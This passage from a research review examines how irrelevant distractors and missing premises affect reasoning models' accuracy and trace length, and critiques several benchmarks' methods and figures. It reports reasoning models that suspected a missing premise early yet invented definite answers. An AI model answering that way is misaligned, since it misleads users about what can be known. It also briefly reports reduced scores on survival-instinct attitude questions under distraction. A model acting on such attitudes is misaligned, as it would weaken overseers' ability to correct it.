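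The milder version of the test helps separate these explanations, since it drops the keywords and the order to use every token. With numerical distractors, all three Claude models still got worse as the budget grew. The smallest budget in this version was 1,024 tokens, so the decline can't have come only from turning reasoning on. With code distractors, the keywords and the order seem to have mattered more, since Opus 4's drop was smaller in the milder version and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy hardly changed.

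Even the milder prompt names a budget, and a generous budget is a hint that the question is hard. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter would have to change the length without telling the model. One way is to insert tokens that make the model keep reasoning. Gema and colleagues mention a study by Ghosal and colleagues that did this and found that longer reasoning made answers more variable, but they object that inserted tokens don't reflect how models overthink on their own. Another way is to cut off a reasoning trace at several points and ask for an answer each time. This would show whether the model had the right answer at, for example, 500 tokens and lost it by 5,000.

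On claim (a), the results for the Claude models are good evidence that asking for more reasoning lowers accuracy on these questions, but weaker evidence that the extra tokens cause the drop.

### Distractors that did no harm

Gema and colleagues also tried three kinds of distractor with no math or code in them, and with these, accuracy stayed close to perfect at every reasoning length. The largest drop was about 2 points. One kind was about language models, for example that about 90% of them will agree with a user who thinks there are four items. Another was the claim that people who are bad at counting overestimate how well they count fruit. The third was a reflection on whether two people perceive the essence of an apple in the same way.

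The remark about four items contains a wrong answer to the question, but the models didn't give that answer. So including a number may not be enough to make a distractor harmful. The harmful ones contain something to work out, such as a probability or a piece of code, and the question that follows uses the word "Calculate".

However, the researchers ran this test on only three models: Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3. The two OpenAI models hadn't got worse with numbers or code at controlled length either, so the evidence for a contrast comes only from Claude Sonnet 4.

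The same three models showed no inverse scaling on GSM-IC or on ordinary arithmetic problems. For GSM-IC, Gema's team kept only the hardest distractors, which were on the same topic as the problem and contained numbers of a similar size. They suggest that even these were easy to ignore, whereas the distractors in Misleading Math look harder than the question itself. Another possible reason is that the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on each of these problems, whatever the budget, which is less than they wrote on the counting questions. The results therefore can't rule out a decline in accuracy at greater lengths.

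Gema and colleagues acknowledge that their counting questions are artificial. For the journal version, published in December 2025, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write more natural distractors, five for each of 200 questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 still got worse as the reasoning budget grew, so stilted wording isn't the whole explanation.

The same model wrote the new distractors and checked that they didn't change the answer, so some of the 200 questions may be ambiguous. In the LessWrong post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, most of the clauses Claude wrote failed a second model's check. A model that reasons longer is more likely to notice an ambiguity and act on it.

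### When more distractors helped

While reading the traces, Gema and colleagues noticed that models often judged a question's difficulty by its appearance. To test this, they wrote trivial questions that resemble famous puzzles. One gives a 50.7% chance that at least two people in a room of *n* share a birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are. The expected answer is 1. In the birthday problem, 50.7% is the probability for 23 people. Google DeepMind once put a question like this on a recruitment page to catch applicants who used language models.

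The 812 questions had up to seven distractors each. The models' responses often began by likening the problem to a known paradox, then applied that paradox's complicated solution. When reasoning length was controlled, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse as they reasoned longer. But adding distractors tended to make every model more accurate, and o3 improved the most.

The researchers argue that the extra text hid the resemblance to the famous puzzle, so the models responded to the actual question. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. They could have added distractors that left the puzzle easy to recognize. If accuracy had still gone up, the explanation would be wrong.

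The expected answer is also open to dispute. "In a room of *n* people" can be a general statement about any such room, just as "in a deck of 52 cards" doesn't mean there is one deck on the table. On that reading, the question doesn't specify the number of rooms, and a model may have had good reason not to answer 1.

### Sleep, stress and grades

The team also had the models predict students' grades, on a scale from 0 to 10, in a task based on real data. Each of the 500 questions describes a student by features such as stress level and daily hours of study, sleep and physical activity. One student, whose real grade was 7.3, studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and spent 9 on physical activity. Claude Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning and 6.7 with a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it predicted 5, on the grounds that the student must be exhausted.

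Gema and colleagues published correlations that show the same shift across all the students. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The correlation with real grades was 0.73 for study hours and −0.10 for sleep.

| Correlation of Claude Opus 4's predictions with | No reasoning | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
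| study hours | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| sleep | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| the real grade | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

As Opus 4 reasoned more, it gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep, which hardly matters in this dataset. Most of the change came when it went from no reasoning to some, and larger reasoning budgets added little. This looks more like a difference between a quick guess and an explained one than a steady effect of length. A model that has to give reasons may use ones that sound sensible, such as that tired students do badly.

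Stress does help to predict grades in this dataset, so it is not strictly a distractor. Higher stress goes with better grades, with a correlation of 0.53, but Opus 4 assumed the opposite once it began to reason.

Results varied across the other models. At controlled reasoning lengths, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini also made larger errors as they reasoned longer, while Qwen3-32B made smaller ones. At natural lengths, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini clearly got worse with longer reasoning.

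Including 8 or 16 other students with their grades in the prompt largely solved the problem. All the models made smaller errors, and longer reasoning now hurt only o3-mini. Models looked for the most similar student among the examples and stayed close to that student's grade. This works only if the examples are representative. When they came from a different group of students, typical errors rose from about 0.2 grade points to more than 1.2, and longer reasoning didn't reduce them.

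Written advice helped less than examples. When the prompt included a statement that researchers often find study hours to be the strongest predictor, most models still got worse with larger reasoning budgets. Gema and colleagues report that the models fixated on that statement and neglected the other features.

### Newer models

All nine models came out in the first five months of 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. The journal version added questions but used the same generation of models. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeats the natural-length test on other tasks and finds a decline whenever hard distractors are present. That test has the same weakness, because it sorts answers by length.

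The counting questions are public, so anyone could run the controlled-length test on a current model, but a perfect score would be hard to interpret because the model might have seen the questions in training. The dataset includes a marker string that lets developers filter it out of their training data, but only if they look for the string. New questions of the same kind would be a safer test and easy to write.

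## Does the effect appear in documents, exams, tool use and images?

Distractors lower accuracy on tasks much more realistic than counting fruit, including questions about documents, graduate exam problems, customer service with tools, and questions about images. It is less clear whether longer reasoning adds to the harm. Some irrelevant text makes models reason longer, but a short irrelevant passage in an economics problem and extra objects in a picture do not.

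### Eleven datasets with irrelevant text added

*Lost in the Noise* introduces NoisyBench, a set of 2,766 questions from 11 existing datasets. In three, the model answers questions using documents returned by a search. Three test reasoning with competition math, graduate-level science and logic problems. Three test for social bias and for attitudes such as a survival instinct. In the last two, the model uses tools as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline.

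The model gets each question in four settings: with no irrelevant text, or preceded by random documents, random chat histories from real users, or a hard negative that resembles the question. The document datasets came with their own hard negatives, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the rest. Most of the distractors exceed 12,000 tokens, making them much longer than the single clauses used in GSM-NoOp.

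The table gives the average scores of the seven reasoning models in the study. The last column was recalculated from the scores on the individual datasets.

| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives | Loss with hard negatives | Same loss with an ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 | 35.4% | 26.1% |
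| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 | 34.2% | 24.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 30.3% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 | 43.9% | 35.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 | 80.6% | 44.7% |

The averages are harmonic means, which divide the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals. Scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary mean of 50 but a harmonic mean of 18, so one very low score can greatly reduce the average.

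This matters most for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The paper's headline claim that distractors cut performance by up to 80% comes from this model's 80.6% loss. Its score on the shop dataset fell from 10.2 to 0.8. If that score had stayed at 10.2, the harmonic mean would have fallen by 43%.

The customer service datasets are also scored more strictly than the others, because the model has to succeed in every one of several attempts. A model that succeeds 90% of the time succeeds in all four of four attempts 66% of the time. If its success rate drops to 70%, that falls to 24%. On most of the other datasets, one correct attempt out of several, often eight, is enough. With eight attempts, a model whose success rate per attempt fell from 90% to 50% would still pass more than 99% of questions. NoisyBench's scoring therefore exaggerates the harm on some datasets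 and hides it on others.

Gemini-2.5-Pro's losses were uneven too. With hard negatives, its score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on one document dataset and from 87.3 to 37.4 on another, but only from 65.6 to 64.0 on the third. On the 2025 AIME it fell from 87.7 to 83.2, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 76.0 to 41.4 on the same problems. Because the losses vary so much between models and tasks, a single average is a weak predictor of how a given model will do on a given task.

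The paper also argues that random text alone can make a model misaligned. As evidence, it cites drops on a test of social bias, from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1, but those drops occurred with hard negatives. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0. Other results support the claim better. For example, random chat histories lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on the survival instinct questions from 84.4 to 53.7. None of these losses required an attacker, though attackers can also plant distracting text.

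Some of the hard negatives may have changed the right answer. Gemini-2.5-Pro checked the distractors it had written, and this filter removed only 2.7% of the examples. In the LessWrong replication of GSM-NoOp, a second model rejected 88% of the clauses that Claude had written. A separate document is less likely than an inserted clause to change the meaning of a question, but the gap between the two rates is large enough to raise doubts about the filter.

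### Similar text makes the trace longer

To see what makes a distractor harmful, *Lost in the Noise* sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by how similar they were in meaning. Accuracy fell and the number of reasoning tokens rose from the least similar group to the most similar. Longer distractors did not have this effect and went with slightly shorter outputs, so the models weren't reasoning more just because they had read more. The paper infers that a model spends time checking whether similar text is useful.

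This supports claim (c), that a defect in the question lengthens the reasoning trace. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, because it pools random documents, chats and hard negatives. The most similar group is presumably mostly hard negatives, which also differ from random text in other ways.

The researchers also repeated Gema and colleagues' natural-length test. On clean questions, longer traces were less accurate on the social bias and logic datasets but more accurate on the shop dataset and one of the document datasets. With hard negatives, longer traces were less accurate on every dataset. This doesn't show that length caused the errors, since a model may write a long trace because it is working carefully on a clean question or because it is stuck on a hard negative.

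A test of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one, has a similar limitation. On the Misleading Math questions, Qwen3-4B attended much more to the distractors when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. The extra attention could have caused the errors, but the model would also attend more to the distractors if it were already going to use them in its answer.

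The results for agents come closer to a controlled test. The researchers gave the models tools, such as search and a calculator, and had them work in several planned steps. This raised scores on clean questions, but in all three settings with distractors, the agent did worse than the same model without the tools. The researchers suggest that agents rely too heavily on what their tools return and build later steps on conclusions that a distractor has already influenced. Agents may also base new searches on misleading text, which brings in more irrelevant material.

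This comparison keeps the model fixed and includes clean questions, as a good test of claim (a) should. The extra steps hurt only when distractors were present. But the agents also had tools that gave them new text, so they differed from the plain models in more than the amount of reasoning.

Larger Qwen3 models generally lost less performance than smaller ones, but the 14-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions did about equally well, which is one reason the paper turns to a special training method. NoisyBench includes no instruction-tuned models, so it provides no evidence on claim (b), that reasoning models do worse than instruction-tuned ones.

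### A red herring in an economics exam

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models with different reasoning abilities on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verifiable answer. Each problem comes in four versions, with or without a red herring and with or without the closing request "Provide a complete explanation." The red herring is an irrelevant passage of about 37 words in a problem of about 226. Every model answered every version five times, which produced 45,402 scored answers.

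The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy hardly changed. The most affected model lost 27.3 points. The loss was about the same whether or not the models reasoned by default.

| Type of model | Number of models | Accuracy without red herring | Accuracy with red herring | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
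|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

This counts against the idea that reasoning amplifies the harm or protects a model from it. But the differences between the groups are uncertain, and the true loss for models that reason by default could be anywhere from about 8 points smaller to 3 points larger than for models with no reasoning mode. As Akimitsu points out, failing to find a difference doesn't show that the groups are alike. The models that reason by default lost the smallest share of their correct answers, as did the reasoning models on GSM-NoOp. But these are different models from different companies, so something other than reasoning may explain the pattern.

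Asking the models to explain their answers raised accuracy by 7.0 points without the irrelevant passage and by 5.5 points with it. That difference is well within the margin of error, so explaining helped in general but didn't help the models ignore the passage.

The request to explain also provides a rough test of whether writing more amplifies a distractor's effect within the same model. When asked to explain, models that can reason but don't by default wrote about 64% more, and models with no reasoning mode wrote about twice as much. The red herring lowered scores by 13.1 points with the request and 11.6 points without it, a difference that is again within the margin of error. The test shows almost nothing about models that reason by default, because the request barely changed the length of their reasoning traces.

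The exam results don't support claim (c). The red herring changed the number of reasoning tokens by about 1%, with a margin of error of roughly 10%. Models with no reasoning mode wrote 13% less when it was present.

Wrong answers caused by the red herring are hard to spot, because the final answer followed from the written reasoning about as often with the red herring (85% of cases) as without it (86%). When the models answered the same question five times with the red herring included, those that reason by default changed their answers slightly more often, whereas those with no reasoning mode tended to repeat the same answer. Asking a reasoning model the same question several times might therefore reveal a problem that a single answer would not.

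The evidence for the "more confident" in the paper's title is weaker. In a separate test, the models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. They rated the versions with a red herring 0.18 points easier on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The red herring lowered accuracy more on problems that a model had rated as easy, by 17.6 points in the easiest quarter and 6.1 in the hardest. Part of that gap arises because the models never solved 42% of the problems in the hardest quarter even without the red herring, so their accuracy on those problems could not fall.

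Another language model graded most of the answers, but lenient or confused grading is unlikely to explain the loss. A second grader agreed with the first on 97.6% of a sample, and the loss was larger, at 21 points, on the answers that a fixed rule could grade. It is harder to check whether every red herring is irrelevant, because Akimitsu keeps the problems private so that developers can't train on them, and shares them only with researchers who ask.

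### Harder problems and longer documents

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called GSM-DC to test whether distractors do more harm when a problem takes more steps. Each problem describes a network of quantities, such as the numbers of different shops on several campuses, and some quantities depend on others. One path through the network leads to the answer, and everything off that path is a distractor. The researchers could therefore vary the number of steps (two to five) separately from the number of distractors (one to 15).

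On problems that required five steps, Grok-3-Beta got every step right 43% of the time with one distractor and 19% of the time with 15. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 26% to 2%. Accuracy on final answers fell less, perhaps partly because the problems use arithmetic modulo 5, which allows only five possible answers.

Yang and colleagues report that accuracy fell more steeply on problems with more steps. They describe the error rate as roughly proportional to *m*^δ, where *m* is the number of distractors and δ measures sensitivity to them. For Grok-3-Beta, they put δ at 0.11 for two steps and 0.49 for five. The second value doesn't fit the accuracy figures if any problem with a wrong step counts as an error. The error rate rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13. An exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by 3.8, taking it past 100%. The harm may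 still grow with the number of steps, but these exponents don't reliably measure how fast.

The number of steps a problem needs is also different from the length of the trace a model writes. A five-step problem takes more writing than a two-step one, but it requires more correct decisions too. If a model had a 5% chance of using a distractor at each step, it would avoid them all on about 90% of two-step problems and 77% of five-step problems. GSM-DC's results are consistent with errors accumulating this way, but they don't show that writing more about the same problem does harm.

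Distractors can also greatly reduce accuracy when a model doesn't produce a long reasoning trace. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) tested instruction-tuned models on questions whose answers were in one passage among up to 128,000 tokens of other text. They varied how many of the other passages were hard negatives, which were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. The rest was filler or random text from Wikipedia. Most of the loss in accuracy occurred while hard negatives were still a small share of the distracting text. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suffered 58% of its total loss by the time they made up 10%.

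Gao and colleagues explain this with the way models divide their attention. All the tokens compete for a fixed total, so the useful passage gets a share of approximately

1 / (1 + (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*),

where *p* is the proportion of hard negatives. The numbers *a* and *b* represent how strongly the distracting text would compete for attention if it were all filler or all hard negatives. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *b* was about 340 times as large as *a*. When hard negatives make up 10% of the distracting text, they therefore draw 34 / (34 + 0.9), or about 97%, of the attention that goes to distractors. By then the useful passage has already lost most of its attention, and adding more hard negatives can take away only a little more.

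This account is incomplete. Accuracy fell when Gao and colleagues sharpened the model's attention so that the strongest match got a larger share, although under this account it should have risen. They attribute the fall to the model having been trained without the change.

### Extra objects in images

In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) extended the study of distractors from text to images. Their dataset, Idis, has two parts. The first consists of photos to which they added one to four other objects, and a model has to decide which of nine categories, such as fish, bird or vehicle, best describes the main object. The second consists of math problems with diagrams, to which they added either extra figures or irrelevant sentences. They tested four models with downloadable weights and 7 to 9 billion parameters each.

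Given a photo of a ray, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking correctly chose "fish". When the researchers added a tire to the photo, the model mistook the ray for a sea slug, decided that the tire was more prominent and chose "vehicle". Some errors of this kind are debatable, because a large tire might reasonably count as the main object. The math problems don't have this ambiguity, because the question makes clear which figure it is about.

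Extra objects lowered accuracy but did not make the models reason longer. Qwen3-VL's average response was 397 tokens with one added object and 361 with four. In the math problems, by contrast, the average trace grew from 2,558 to 3,181 words as the number of irrelevant sentences rose from one to four.

Bae and colleagues suggest that this is because models can bring text into their reasoning more easily than images. A model can repeat an irrelevant sentence in its trace and then return to it, whereas it seems to read an image only once. On the math problems, Qwen3-VL mentioned the extra figures in about a quarter of its traces but the irrelevant sentences in at least 95%. Between 41% and 89% of the added length dealt with the distractors, depending on how strictly the researchers counted. Words drawn inside an image hardly lengthened the trace, as was true of objects, so whether a distractor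 is presented as text or as an image seems to matter more than whether it contains language.

In the photo task, the model was right more than 97% of the time when distractors made up less than a fifth of the visual details in its trace, and almost never right when they made up more than half. This could be because a model that is already going to answer "vehicle" mentions the tire, rather than because mentioning the tire leads to that answer. To check, the researchers prevented the model from attending to the distractor details in its trace when it produced the final answer. Accuracy improved, which suggests that those details contributed to the errors.

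The evidence on claim (a), that the same model does worse when it reasons longer, is mixed. Longer answers to the same question were less accurate, but this was another test in which length varied naturally, so something else could have caused both the length and the errors. For example, when the researchers greatly reduced the image resolution, the model reasoned longer and was right less often, presumably because the images were harder to make out.

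Bae and colleagues also requested reasoning budgets of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Changing the budget made little difference, but all three budgets produced much longer traces than the model wrote when no budget was requested. Accuracy was almost the same, which is evidence against (a). Gemini 3 Flash, however, did worse on Idis with a high thinking budget than with a low one. We can't attribute that to the distractors without knowing how the two settings compare on the original images.

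### Reasoning models and the models they came from

*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on distractors for claim (b). It compares reasoning models with non-reasoning models of the same architecture, which removes many of the differences that complicate the economics exam. Its benchmark, Distract-Bench, has 506 questions about charts, diagrams, photos and other images. An image generator added true but irrelevant information to each image, and human experts checked every image.

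In the table, the five models below Qwen2.5-VL-7B are reasoning models built on it, and the model in the last row is the reasoning counterpart of the one above it.

| Model | Clean accuracy | With distractor | Points lost | Outputs that mention the distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 | 19.0% |
| R1-OneVision | 71.9% | 61.3% | 10.7 | 25.1% |
| MM-Eureka | 81.6% | 71.9% | 9.7 | 21.9% |
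| MMR1 | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 | 31.4% |
| Vision-R1 | 77.1% | 66.0% | 11.1 | 19.0% |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2% | 69.4% | 12.8 | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 | 38.9% |

All six reasoning models lost more than their non-reasoning counterparts, by about 4 points on average. The gap didn't appear when Sun and colleagues degraded the same images with blur, noise and similar effects, so it seems specific to meaningful distractors. However, five of the six comparisons use the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If that model happened to do unusually well on these questions, all five gaps would be too large.

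Most of the reasoning models also mentioned the distractors more often than their counterparts, though Vision-R1 did not and the difference for Qwen3-VL was small. In every model, mentions were more common in wrong answers than in correct ones. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking mentioned the distractor in 68% of its wrong answers and 32% of its correct ones. Some mentions are harmless, such as a note that a label is irrelevant, and longer outputs have more room for mentions of any kind.

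OpenAI's models showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, lost 7.5 points, while GPT-5, which is, lost 3.6. The two differ in much more than reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence about claim (b), but it shows that a strong reasoning model can be less distractible than an older model without reasoning.

### Why the studies disagree

For Idis, Bae and colleagues compared the same model's traces with different numbers of distractors, while for Distract-Bench, Sun and colleagues compared different models on the same distractors. A reasoning model could mention distractors more often than its base model without writing a longer trace when an image contains more of them. With the Idis photos, details about distractors seem to replace other details. As the researchers added objects, the total number of visual details in a trace stayed about the same, but more of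 them came from the distractors.

The economics exam is harder to reconcile with the other results because its red herrings were text in the prompt and still didn't lengthen the traces. This may be because distractors create different kinds of work. An irrelevant percentage or an extra angle gives a model something more to calculate or rule out. In an economics problem, as Akimitsu points out, the model first has to judge which situation it faces, for example whether a budget limit matters, and a red herring can lead it to the wrong judgment. The model then writes a different solution, but not necessarily a longer one. The 37 extra words are also a small part of an economics problem, whereas distractors make up most of the text in a counting question.

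The results for reasoning models on the exam and Distract-Bench differ less than their conclusions suggest. The exam results are uncertain enough that reasoning models could be losing about 3 points more than the others, close to the average gap of 4 points on Distract-Bench. The exam covers many more models, but Distract-Bench is better at detecting a small effect of reasoning training because it compares matched models. Most of these matched models are small and built on the same base, so the gap may not hold for larger ones.

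## What do reasoning models do when a premise is missing?

When a premise is missing, a model should notice the gap early and ask for what it needs. Most of the reasoning models that Fan and colleagues tested in early 2025 instead wrote much more than they had on the intact question, often two to four times as much, and then usually gave a definite answer. DeepSeek R1 declined to answer only 16.5% of school math problems with a premise removed. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, declined 46.9% of them and wrote a sixteenth as much.

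OpenAI's o1 was an exception. It reasons before it answers, yet it declined 55.7%, more than any of the instruction-tuned models did.

### Four sets of unanswerable questions

Fan and colleagues made their questions in three ways. For one set, a program generated 50 formulas, such as ln(*a* + *b*), by nesting variables and operators up to three levels deep. The model has to find the value of each formula, but every formula contains at least one symbol that has no assigned value and isn't a well-known constant.

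Another set comes from SVAMP, a collection of elementary-school word problems that each consist of a short story and a question. The researchers shuffled the questions among the stories and kept 300 mismatched pairs after checking them by hand. In one pair, Paco eats some of his sweet and salty cookies, and the question is how many pencils "she" has.

Each problem in the remaining two sets is missing a premise. The researchers took GSM8K problems with two or three numerical facts, deleted one fact at random, and discarded any problem that was still solvable, which left 582. In one of them, Kyle bought last year's best-selling book for $19.50, and the solver must find the original price without being given the discount. The researchers also read through 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and removed a necessary premise from 58. Recognizing that one of these has become unsolvable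 can take real mathematical work.

Only the GSM8K and MATH questions come with an intact version, so only they can be used to measure how much a missing premise adds to a model's reasoning. They also best fit the formal definition of a missing premise. The shuffled set pairs each story with a question from another story, without deleting anything.

To count abstentions, the researchers gave GPT-4o the last two paragraphs of each response and asked whether those paragraphs described the information as insufficient. A response that pointed out the missing premise at the start but ended with a worked example could therefore count as a failure to abstain.

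### Longer traces and fewer abstentions

The table shows results for ten of the twelve models. The token counts are for GSM8K and include the reasoning and the final answer.

| Model | Reasoning model | Tokens, intact | Tokens, premise removed | Abstains, premise removed | Abstains, formulas | Abstains, shuffled questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 212 | 202 | 46.9% | 70.0% | 96.3% |
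| Gemini 1.5 | no | 156 | 103 | 54.5% | 20.0% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | no | 148 | 131 | 53.8% | 85.7% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | no | 246 | 219 | 44.0% | 44.0% | 98.3% |
| s1.1-32B | yes | – | 5,024 | 16.0% | 18.0% | 57.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | yes | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% | 42.0% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | yes | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% | 6.0% | 84.3% |
| o3-mini | yes | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% | 76.0% | 93.0% |
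| o1-mini | yes | 449 | 762 | 40.0% | 66.0% | 96.7% |
| o1 | yes | 348 | 838 | 55.7% | 78.0% | 99.0% |

The paper reports the same response lengths for s1.1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on intact problems (1,896 tokens for GSM8K and 5,037 for MATH). Two different models are very unlikely to match on both, so this is almost certainly a copying error, and the table leaves the figure out.

When a premise was removed, the other reasoning models wrote between 1.7 (o1-mini) and 4.4 (R1-Distill) times as much. The instruction-tuned models wrote slightly less, except Gemini, which wrote about a third less. Each model is compared with itself on nearly identical questions, so this is good evidence for claim (c), that the defect makes the trace longer, at least in reasoning models. The effect was weaker on the competition problems, where the intact versions already take a lot of work. On those,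 o1 went from 2,502 tokens to 4,189, and o1-mini only from 1,913 to 2,193.

Models abstained much more often when the defect was easy to see. R1 declined 84% of the shuffled questions, so it can reject a question that makes no sense. It declined far fewer of the questions that looked like ordinary school problems but lacked one number. It declined even fewer of the formulas, perhaps because a row of symbols looks like a puzzle that can be solved.

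The MATH results are less reliable than the others. R1 abstained on 3.8% of the MATH questions with missing premises, GPT-4o on 15.4% and o1 on 30.8%. The paper lists 58 questions, but all the percentages in that column match a total of 52, so these three correspond to 2, 8 and 16 questions. Gemma-2-27B abstained on 38.5%, but it also abstained on 11.5% of the intact problems, so part of its score may reflect a general tendency to abstain. This was hardly an issue on GSM8K, where no model abstained on more than about 1.4% of the intact problems.

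### Is reasoning training to blame?

Fan and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning training handle missing premises much better than reasoning models. On average they did, but individual models varied widely. With 582 questions, o1's lead over GPT-4o is too large to be due to chance, though its lead over Gemini 1.5 could be. On the formulas, both o1 and o3-mini beat every instruction-tuned model except Gemma. Gemini 1.5, which had no reasoning training, scored only 20%.

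These models come from different companies and differ in many ways, so a fairer test of claim (b), that reasoning models do worse than instruction-tuned ones, is to compare the one pair in the table that shares a starting point. s1.1-32B is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained further on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1. With that training, abstention fell from 44% to 16% on the GSM8K problems, from 44% to 18% on the formulas and from 98% to 57% on the shuffled questions. On the MATH problems it stayed at 15.4%. Reasoning training can therefore make a model much less likely to abstain, though o1's results suggest that it doesn't have to.

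Among the reasoning models, those with the longest traces on GSM8K tended to abstain least. This doesn't establish claim (a), that the same model does worse when it reasons longer, because the study ran each model at only one effort setting. Abstaining could also be what shortens the traces, since a model can stop writing once it abstains but has to continue if it is still trying to find a number. That alone would give models that abstain often a shorter average trace.

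### What fills the extra text

The simplest question in the study is "What is the value of *a*?", with no other information. DeepSeek R1 generated thousands of tokens in response and answered 2.

A longer example shows how such a trace can grow. The question asks for the value of ((γ)) + Ξ, two Greek letters with no meaning assigned to them. Gemini 1.5 went through the usual mathematical uses of both symbols, noted that the expression lacked definitions and answered that it was undefined. The reasoning model s1.1 also began by noting that the symbols had no context, but then suggested that the question might be a trick. It said the answer might be 19, because the word "gamma" has five letters and Ξ is the 14th letter of the Greek alphabet. Dozens of paragraphs later, after discussing chemistry, engineering and the programming language APL, it narrowed the choice to 17 or 63 and answered 63,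 because gamma stands for 3 and xi for 60 in the ancient Greek number system.

Fan and colleagues identify five kinds of step in reasoning traces for questions with a missing premise. The model rereads the question, recalls background knowledge, proposes an assumption, doubts its own reasoning, or checks what it has done. All five are useful on a hard problem that has a solution. Without the missing premise, nothing in the question can confirm an assumption, so the model goes back and tries another.

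Word counts show which of these steps account for most of the growth. The researchers counted certain words in R1's responses to the GSM8K problems. They also counted steps, defined as blocks of text separated by blank lines.

| Average per R1 response | Intact | Premise removed |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 21.2 | 54.2 |
| "perhaps", "maybe", "might" | 4.3 | 44.7 |
| "but" | 7.3 | 49.4 |
| "alternatively" | 1.7 | 16.9 |
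| "wait" | 3.5 | 14.4 |
| "check" | 2.5 | 3.8 |

The number of steps rose by a factor of 2.6, while guessing words rose tenfold. Uses of "check" grew by a smaller factor than the text as a whole. So R1 was making guesses and raising objections to them more than it was rechecking its arithmetic.

The evidence that the steps repeat one another is weaker. The researchers turned each step of s1.1's responses into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar the steps were to each other, with identical steps scoring 1. The average similarity was only slightly higher when a premise was missing (0.50) than when the problem was intact (0.45). Similarity also varied much less from one pair of steps to another when a premise was missing, which Fan and colleagues take as a further sign of redundancy. But they used only responses with more than 50 steps. Intact problems took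 s1.1 an average of 29 steps, so they probably supplied far fewer such responses, and an average over fewer responses is more uneven whether or not the steps are redundant.

### Suspicion by the second step

R1 often detected the missing premise almost immediately. Early in its trace for the question about Kyle's book, it wrote that the text gave no discount and that the problem might be incomplete, in which case nobody could determine the original price. It then wrote that it might need to make an assumption, and it ended with an invented answer. GPT-4o responded to the same question with the formula for a discounted price and a request for the discount.

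To measure how common this is, Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o flag the first step in each trace that expressed doubt about whether the question gave enough information. On the GSM8K problems, it found such a step in 95.5% of R1's traces, 100% of s1.1's and 83.3% of R1-Distill's. On average, the doubt appeared at about the second step for R1 and s1.1 and the fourth for R1-Distill. On the formulas, GPT-4o found such a step in every trace from all four models examined.

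Traces that expressed suspicion of a missing premise rarely ended in an abstention. R1 abstained on 16.5% of the GSM8K problems, so at most about one in six of its such traces can have ended that way. On the formulas, QwQ-32B expressed suspicion in every trace but never abstained.

The high detection rates deserve some caution, because Fan and colleagues report them only for defective questions and say that GPT-4o's judgments were not very stable. They repeated each judgment three times for that reason. With long traces, even a few mistakes per hundred steps add up. Suppose GPT-4o wrongly flagged 5% of steps at random. A trace of 54 steps would then contain at least one flag with a probability of

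1 − 0.95⁵⁴ ≈ 0.94,

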